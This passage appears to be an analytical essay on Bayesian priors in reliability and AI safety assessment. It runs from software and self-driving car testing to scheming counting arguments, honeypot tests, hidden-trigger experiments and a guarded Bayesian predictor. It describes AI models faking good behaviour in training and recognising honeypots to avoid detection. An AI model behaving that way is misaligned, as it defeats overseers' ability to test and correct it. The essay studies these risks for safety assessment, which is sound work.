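*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) describes how the same kind of credence can support a claim about a system with a backup. Suppose a complex main program fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, and a very simple backup program has a 1% chance of containing a fault. Even if a faulty backup always fails when the main program does, the chance that the whole system fails on a given demand is at most 1 in a million. Under the model's assumptions, these two numbers can be multiplied because whether the backup has a fault is settled before a demand arrives. Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities would be unsafe, since a demand that causes one program to fail may well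 be hard for the other.

### Priors that only look cautious

An assessor who is half confident that a system has no faults can spread the other half evenly over all failure probabilities, as Haldane and Jeffreys proposed. This prior is less cautious than it might seem, even though it gives a faulty system an average failure probability of one half. After 1,000 passes, it gives a 99.95% chance of another 1,000, whereas the worst-case prior with the same credence in fault-freeness gives 83%. The chance of at least one failure is more than 300 times higher in the worst case.

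The prior is pessimistic before testing but leads to optimism afterwards. Nearly all the faulty systems it allows for would fail within the first few hundred tests, so a clean record almost rules them out. The prior assigns very little probability to a system that fails about once in 1,000 uses, which is dangerous because it could easily pass the tests and fail soon after. Strigini and Povyakalo call the initial caution "deceptive".

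The worst prior for one question can be too optimistic for another, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose an assessor has a credence of 0.5 that *p* is at most 0.00001 and then sees 1,000 passes. For the claim that *p* is at most 0.01, the worst prior puts the other half of the credence just above 0.01. Reusing that prior to estimate the chance of failure on the next use gives about 0.00001. The worst prior for that estimate puts the other half near 0.0013 and gives about 0.0003, nearly 30 times as much. An assessor therefore has to find the worst prior again for each question.

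### How far an autonomous vehicle must drive

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A developer wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe, and aims to make them 100 times safer. According to a RAND Corporation study that used classical statistics, the developer would need 275 million miles without a fatality. Under the worst-case calculation, it would need 69 million if the assessor starts with a credence of 0.9 that the developer has reached that goal, and 476 million if the starting credence is 0.1.

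Conservative inference can therefore require less testing than a method without a prior, because it takes other evidence into account. With a starting credence of 0.5, it would require about 273 million miles, almost the same as the classical figure. The two figures still have different meanings, because RAND's 95% confidence level limits how often unsafe cars would pass.

The method requires many more miles once there has been a fatality. To support a rate of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the assessor with a credence of 0.9 needs 3.9 billion miles, while an assessor with a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion. Zhao and colleagues assume that even an excellent car has a rate of at least one death per 10¹⁵ miles, from causes such as a burst tyre. Under the least favourable prior, good cars have exactly this minimum rate, so a single death is strong evidence that the car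 is not one of them. If the assessor could not rule out a rate of zero for good cars, no distance would be enough.

Strigini and Povyakalo answer the objection that one failure should not undo so much evidence by pointing to engineering practice. When a product believed to be free of dangerous faults fails, engineers withdraw it and look for the cause, and the old argument for its safety no longer applies. This seems right for a simple shutdown system, but less so for road vehicles, which will have some fatal accidents however good they are. An assessor of road vehicles needs a defensible figure for how often a good vehicle fails.

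Suppose the cars drove the 69 million miles in one city and then move to a second, and the assessor has a credence of 0.99 that they are no more dangerous there than in the first. The cars must then drive another 19 million miles in the second city before the assessor can be 95% confident about that city. If the credence is only 0.8, they must drive 170 million miles there, more than the first city required, because the assessor has no direct belief that the cars meet the developer's goal in the second city.

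More driving in the first city may not help. Let θ be the credence in the goal and φ the credence that the second city is no worse. Without any driving in the second city, the worst-case credence that the cars are safe there cannot exceed (θ + φ − 1)/θ, which is 0.78 when θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.8. More success in the first city eventually lowers the worst-case credence, because it suggests that the cars are nearly perfect there, and the assessor's doubt was that they might do worse elsewhere. The same formula applies if the first setting is a test and the second is real use, so doubt about the link between them limits the worst-case credence however many tests are run.

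### Adding more detailed beliefs

Each early result covered one kind of belief and one question. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) brings many of them together. An assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of intervals and states a credence for each. Every prior that agrees with those credences defines an ordinary Bayesian problem, and the task is to find the lowest answer across all of these problems.

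Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor doesn't have to search through every prior in the collection, because for any prior, another one in the collection gives the same answer and puts each interval's credence at a single point. The assessor then only has to choose one point per interval. For the chance that the next *m* uses all succeed, they work out where those points must go, with or without failures in the record. As the assessor uses more and narrower intervals, the worst case approaches the answer from a single fully specified prior.

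This gives a way to measure how much a conclusion depends on the detailed shape of a prior. In one example, a uniform prior requires 4,602 passes to support a 99% chance that the next 46 uses all succeed. Salako and Muhammad keep only the credences that this prior gives to three intervals of failure probability, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and allow any shape within them. The requirement then rises to 46,861 passes. If one test fails, the required totals, including the tests before the failure, are 9,229 for the uniform prior and 52,320 when the shape is free. Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that fixing the fault and restarting the count can be less cautious than keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the repair made no difference.

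### Evidence for the extra belief

The method does not remove the freedom to choose a prior, because θ is itself a prior credence. A developer who wants approval after 1,000 passes can claim a θ of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Strigini and Povyakalo are themselves sceptical of experts' numbers here. People judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and quickly learn the results, as weather forecasters do, and experts on critical software rarely get that practice.

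Defenders of the method reply that a single credence is easier to support and to challenge than a whole prior distribution. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues suggest treating a development process as drawing one program from all the programs it might have produced. The probability of a fault-free program is then a property of the process, and earlier products provide evidence about it. Salako and colleagues examine reasons for believing that a new version is no worse than an old one. If engineers add an independent safety monitor that can only stop dangerous actions, the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed. Some doubt remains because additions and repairs occasionally make a system worse, but records of past changes can help quantify that doubt.

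A development method's past success gives only limited confidence in its next product. Littlewood and Strigini applied Laplace's rule to development methods. If the last 10 products built with a method all met their requirements, the chance that the next one does is 11/12, or about 0.92. They thought even this was probably optimistic, since the new product may differ from the old ones. Nobody can be certain that the old products had no faults, only that they ran for a long time without failing. A mathematical proof of correctness can contain mistakes, and it applies to a description of the software and its surroundings that may not match reality. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were disappointed to find that nobody was systematically recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

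The objection is therefore correct, but it applies to every method that produces a credence. Conservative inference limits the prior opinion to one or two stated numbers and shows how the answer changes with them. That helps only if someone collects evidence for those numbers. Without it, a θ of 0.9 is as arbitrary as any other prior, and calling the calculation conservative may hide that.

### Implausible worst cases and missing verdicts

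Another objection is that nobody believes the worst prior. It allows only two failure probabilities, one of which lies just above the regulator's limit, wherever that limit is set. Salako and Muhammad agree that such priors do not describe the assessor's opinion. The opinion consists of the stated constraints, and the worst prior shows what they do not rule out. Anyone who finds the result too pessimistic can state and defend further beliefs. Suppose an assessor has a credence of 0.5 that *p* is at most 0.00001, and can also defend a credence of 0.3 that it lies between 0.00001 and 0.001. After 1,000 passes, adding the second belief raises the worst-case credence that *p* is at most 0.001 from 0.73 to 0.89.

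I would not call this a complete answer. <br>

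## Where AI safety arguments get their priors

Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state at least one belief that does not come from the tests. An AI safety case can rely on such a belief without stating it, and readers then have to look for it in the step from the test results to the conclusion.

### From evaluation results to a safety case

A safety case needs an argument that links its evidence, such as test results, to its claim about the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* sorts these arguments by the kind of reasoning they use and gives examples of each. All the examples need some assumption about cases that nobody has tested:

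| Reasoning | Example | Assumption about untested cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | A system's policies, tests, access controls and monitoring all meet their criteria, so it is safe | Meeting those criteria is enough for safety |
| Inductive | A new model does at least as well as its predecessors on safety benchmarks | Benchmark scores indicate safety in use as well for the new model as for the old ones |
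| Abductive | Engineers traced repeated crashes to a memory leak and fixed it, and the crashes stopped | No other cause is waiting to appear |
| Statistical | A system's estimated risk score is 0.18 and the limit is 0.25 | The test and field data represent later use |
| Analogical | A diagnostic tool differs only in its interface from one that hospitals have used safely for two years | The new interface does not affect safety |

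Even a deductive argument can depend on induction. In another of the paper's examples, a developer argues that its system follows the company's safety framework, that no system following the framework poses unacceptable risks, and that the system's risk is therefore acceptable. The conclusion follows, but the premise about the framework is an inductive assumption because it covers systems that nobody has built yet.

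One of the paper's two examples of an inductive argument is the successor model described at the start, whose two predecessors people had used safely for over a year. That year may include millions of conversations, which are good evidence about the two old models. But only two cases bear on whether a model with good benchmark scores turns out to be safe in use. Under a uniform prior on the chance that such a model is safe, Laplace's rule gives the new one a 3/4 chance of being safe, and Jeffreys' prior gives it 5/6. A developer who is much more confident must be relying on other knowledge, such as that all three models came from nearly the same training process.

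In the other example, a developer compares a new model with widely used ones such as ChatGPT and Gemini, finds that it scores at least as well on safety benchmarks, and concludes that it is safe. The developer is assuming that the widely used models are safe enough, and that equal scores mean equal safety even though models from different companies may have different training data, safeguards and users. Suppose an established model has one serious failure per million conversations, and the benchmarks cover only the kinds of failure that make up a tenth of these. A new model could match it on the benchmarks but have every other kind of serious failure ten times as often, which would make its overall rate about nine times as high.

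Gaps like this are common in published work. The paper reviews 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments, and finds that comparisons often use a baseline system with no mention of whether it had been shown to be safe.

### How far a prior moves a sparse evaluation

Sometimes a few dozen results are enough to make the choice of prior almost irrelevant. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, describe an entry for a competition to predict how AI systems will do on benchmarks. The program sees at most 31 results for a given system on a given benchmark and has to predict the others. If *s* of the first *n* results are successes, it puts the probability of another success at

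(2*m* + *s*) / (2 + *n*)

Here *m* is the prior estimate of the success rate. The formula is Carnap's rule with λ = 2, so the prior counts for as much as two results. The team set *m* from about 17.7 million public responses, using the same model's record on other benchmarks when they had enough of it and otherwise an overall average of 0.507.

To see how much the prior mattered, they replayed the same results with different priors. The replay covered 79 system-benchmark pairs, with eight random selections of results for each. They scored predictions by average squared distance from the outcomes, so lower is better. Always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25.

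| Prior estimate of the success rate | Number of results the prior counts for | Score after 31 results |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to past data | 2 | 0.1742 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.1751 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1742 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.1744 |
| Fitted to past data | 32 | 0.1919 |

When the prior counts for 2 results, moving its estimate from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the prediction after 31 results by only 0.048. The weight of the prior mattered more. If it counted for 32 results, the same move would change the prediction by 0.41. The fitted prior did not help on these benchmarks. Before any results, it scored 0.253, slightly worse than always predicting 0.5, and averaged over all stages it did slightly worse than a plain prior estimate of 0.5.

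This is reassuring for anyone estimating whether a system succeeds on 40% or 60% of tasks, but much less so for claims about rare failures, where ratios matter more than differences. Suppose two assessors use this rule with prior estimates of 0.1 and 0.001 for the chance of failure. After 31 passes, their predictions are 0.006 and 0.00006. After 1,000 passes, they are 0.0002 and 0.000002, so one assessor expects 200 failures in the next million uses and the other expects 2. The difference between the predictions has almost vanished, but one is still 100 times the other and will remain so after any number of passes.

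The seen and unseen results in the replay were also alike by design, because the team split each benchmark's questions at random. Ergun and colleagues warn that a weak prior gives no protection if the observed results are unrepresentative, and that a narrow uncertainty range in their model does not guarantee real-world accuracy.

### Counting arguments about scheming

An AI is scheming if it fakes good behaviour during training and testing to pursue some other goal later. Scheming is a kind of delayed failure, so a clean record might not lower an assessor's credence in it. That makes the prior unusually important, and much of the debate about that prior concerns a counting argument.

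*Scheming AIs*, a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, sets out this argument. An AI that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high rewards in training. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now helps it achieve whatever it wants. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for training to end in scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial credence unless we have a reason to think training avoids them. He admits that this version is not especially principled.

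Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems, and the network trains on 992 of them. A function that gets those 992 right could give any of the 19,999 possible sums as its answer to each of the others, so almost every such function is useless outside the training data. If we judged by counting, we would expect training to find a useless one, but real networks learn to add.

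Ordinary training somehow avoids bad functions, even though networks can represent them. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly elsewhere. They succeeded, and the bad networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope object that both arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are listed. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) makes the same objection with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle much like the cube factory. If we draw a straight line across a circle at random, the chance that it is longer than a side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits inside is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether we pick the line's endpoints, its distance from the centre or its midpoint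 at random. Similarly, the share of goals that lead to scheming depends on how we list goals, and the list may have little to do with how training works.

### Replies to the objection

Some defenders reply that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so counting settings predicts that networks will learn to add. In the discussion below the essay, one reader argues that counting this way still favours scheming, because a goal such as helpfulness takes some effort to specify, whereas "pursue whatever goal happens to be there" is a short description that covers a huge number of goals.

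Another reader in the same discussion points out that if the weights come from simplicity, it is unclear what the counting adds. Most guesses about a coin's bias are wrong, but after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

Others reply that success at addition is little evidence about scheming. A network that memorises its training data gives wrong answers to new problems, so we can see that training has avoided this outcome. But a schemer also gives good answers to new problems for as long as that serves its goal, so a network could generalise well and still scheme. This seems right. The addition example refutes the rule "expect whatever is most numerous", but it does not show that training avoids schemers.

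Another reply is that friendly goals would be a small share of almost any list of goals we could write. In response, *counting arguments in ai safety* argues that this counts lists instead of goals. Perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The outcome depends on the selection process, and nobody yet knows how hard it is to build one that reliably produces friendly goals. The paper accepts that counting provides some evidence, though the evidence is weaker the further the counting is from how training works.

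Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the counting argument does not justify a number that low, because it only removes one reason for a higher one. They also need evidence that training actively disfavours schemers, and they offer some. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that nobody is testing it. This is the right kind of evidence, but they present it only briefly and leave the details to a later essay.

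### What would support either prior

One source of evidence is a honeypot, a situation in which an AI could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that honeypots can reveal a misaligned system but never provide robust evidence that a system is aligned, because a sophisticated system might recognise the test.

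The confidence that a clean result justifies depends on the prior. Suppose an assessor starts with credence 0.5 in scheming, split equally between schemers that recognise every honeypot and careless schemers that take the bait one time in 100. After 1,000 honeypots without an incident, the careless schemers are almost ruled out and the credence in scheming is 0.33. More honeypots would not lower it further. An assessor who started at 0.001, split the same way, would end at 0.0005. Both assessors saw the same results, but their credences still differ by a factor of more than 600.

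Evidence about what training tends to produce would bear on the prior itself. Langosco and colleagues gave a small example in 2023. They trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Pessimists can point out that the AI learned the wrong rule when the training data fitted both. Optimists can reply that a few varied examples were enough to correct it, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those examples.

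A schemer would also behave well in the varied examples, so experiments on scheming can't rely on a model's behaviour in training to tell what it has learned. Researchers could train many small models on data that fit both an honest rule and a rule with a hidden trigger, then activate the trigger and count how many models had learned the second rule. Finding hardly any, even when the trigger was simple, would support a low prior on scheming, while finding many would support a high one. Applying either result to a much larger model would still require assuming that training works similarly at both sizes.

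### Safety from a Bayesian predictor

Another line of research puts a prior inside the AI system. The idea is to build an AI that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, and to block any action whose estimated risk is too high. Earlier work showed how to bound the risk if the prior gives positive weight to the true theory of the world.

The argument uses Ville's inequality, which also underlies tests that allow repeated looks at the data. Let *w* be the prior weight of the true theory. Its posterior weight can fall through bad luck as data come in, but the chance that it ever falls below δ*w* is at most δ. Suppose the AI considers every theory whose posterior weight is at least δ*w* and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those considered, so the AI never underestimates the risk.

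To use this guarantee, someone has to supply a value for *w*. If *w* is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the AI considers every theory with a posterior weight of at least 0.0005. Suppose its two theories about a system are that the system never fails and that it passes every test but fails in use. If the second theory has a prior weight of 0.001, the AI will keep considering it after any number of clean tests and will refuse to let anyone use the system. If its prior weight is 0.0001, the AI will ignore it from the start. If that theory is true, the guarantee does not cover the mistake, because *w* would then be 0.0001, not 0.01. But if someone sets *w* to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to be safe, the AI would have to take seriously almost every theory that fits the data, including some that predict disaster from nearly any action.

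Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a different danger, that the predictor itself might develop goals and slant its answers to serve them. They would train it to approximate the posterior from a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its predictions. The training data would record most text as something a person said, so that the predictor learns to explain people's claims and aims rather than adopt them. A separate guardrail would withhold an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too much.

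Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they group predictors by how well each fits the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, weighted by how likely each predictor is at the random start of training. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were 1 in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which few predictors would make by chance, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such errors.

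The argument for a small R is also a counting argument, but it reaches the opposite conclusion from Carlsmith's. Carlsmith asks what goal an AI has if it already plans ahead and understands its training, whereas Bengio and colleagues count all predictors, most of which pursue no goal. Their count has a firmer basis than a list of goals, because training starts with a real random process that engineers choose. Whether the count supports safety depends on C, and therefore on whether their kind of training avoids producing a predictor with goals.

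### What "neutral" can mean

The theorem compares the trained predictor with the posterior, not with the truth. Bengio and colleagues say it does not establish whether the posterior identifies the relevant dangers. That depends on the data and on the prior, which they intend to be "broad and epistemically neutral".

They require the prior to give every causal model some weight. This makes it neutral in the sense that it rules nothing out, but a dangerous hypothesis could still have a weight of 0.1 or of one in a trillion. They suggest a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions, which fixes the weights once someone has chosen a language for the descriptions. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and the data cannot distinguish a safe hypothesis from one with a hidden trigger. If the trigger adds 5 bits to the description in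 one language, the chance of disaster is about 1 in 33, and the guardrail blocks the action. In another language the trigger might add 15 bits, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 33,000, so the guardrail allows the same action.

Bengio and colleagues also use "neutral" to mean that nobody has designed the prior or the data to steer the world towards some outcome. The requirement is sensible, and outsiders could partly check it by inspecting how a developer made its choices. It protects against manipulation, but people with no wish to influence anything can still, by mistake, choose a prior that gives a real danger too little weight.

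### Scores and ratings

The prior can also disappear when a developer summarises its conclusion in a score or a phrase. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives a statistical example in which the system is acceptable because its risk score of 0.18 is below the limit of 0.25. Suppose the score is the share of tests that the system failed. If it failed 180 of 1,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.20, which is under the limit. If it failed 2 of 11, the score is the same but the bound is 0.47. Anyone who approves the system on the second record must have had some other reason to expect a low failure rate.

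A verbal risk rating can hide whether it rests on test results or on the prior. Suppose two developers both call the risk that their model is misaligned "low", and both mean a probability of 1%. One started at 50%, and its model passed tests that a misaligned model would have had only about a 1% chance of passing. The other started at 1%, and its model passed tests that any misaligned model would have passed. Their published conclusions could be identical, even though the second developer's tests added nothing to its prior.

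A change in the rating is just as hard to interpret. If a developer calls the risk "very low" for one model and "low" for the next, the new model may have done worse on the tests, the developer may have become less sure that its tests can detect misalignment, or it may have started using the words differently. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know the developer's credence before the tests, how likely a misaligned model would be to produce the same results, and what range of probabilities each phrase covers.

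### The demand to declare assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers who rely on evaluations to publish the assumptions behind them, justify each one, and submit the justifications to outside experts. They also argue that development should stop if the evaluations reveal unacceptable danger or the justifications are inadequate.

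For an existing model, they identify three main assumptions: evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, the tests use tasks that a dangerous model could not fail, and evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities. Predicting what future models will be able to do takes more assumptions, including that warning signs will appear long enough before dangerous abilities for someone to act.

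One of Barnett and Thiergart's examples shows how badly the assumption that an evaluation reveals a model's full abilities can fail. In a test of whether AI models could exploit a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases. When other researchers gave it better tools and a better procedure, it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show what a model can do but can't establish what it can't do.

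An assessor can express this assumption as a number. Suppose the prior credence that a model has some dangerous ability is 0.2, and evaluators look for it and find nothing. If they had a 95% chance of detecting the ability if it was present, the credence falls to about 0.01. If they had only a 50% chance, it falls to 0.11. A developer who reports only that the evaluators found nothing has left out the chance of detection, so readers can't tell which conclusion is justified.

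Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, argues that a seemingly cautious rule has an absurd consequence. The rule is to draw no conclusions about general abilities from behaviour unless a theory implies that the system could have them. Suppose an ability requires a certain internal feature, and success on a test is evidence of the ability only in systems known to have the feature. If we don't know whether a system has it, then under the rule we shouldn't raise our credence in the ability when the system succeeds. But success would raise that credence if the feature were present, so to keep our overall credence in the ability unchanged, we have to lower our credence in the feature. Success then counts as evidence against the feature and failure as evidence for it, so the rule can commit an assessor to strange priors.

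Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the main assumptions when the danger is human misuse, because evaluators only have to find what an attacker could find. They see no current way to do so for an AI that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no evaluator discovered. Their proposal would therefore stop some development even if no test had revealed a danger. It also needs a standard for adequate justification. For high-risk systems, they suggest the assumptions should hold "with very high probability", but reviewers need their own priors to judge that. A published list of assumptions lets reviewers see what they are being asked to believe and disagree about one assumption at a time.

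Published research has met this demand only in part. The review of 112 studies available up to August 2025 found that many safety cases do not state how independent, recent or complete their evidence is, and that at most a tenth of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after release. It proposes templates in which a developer must state any baseline or threshold, the standards for the evidence, and the changes that would require a new assessment. Bengio and colleagues list the assumptions behind their theorem and the dangers it leaves out. Ergun and colleagues disclose the most about the prior itself. They publish its formula, the data behind it and the results of replacing it, although the answer to their question hardly depends on the prior.
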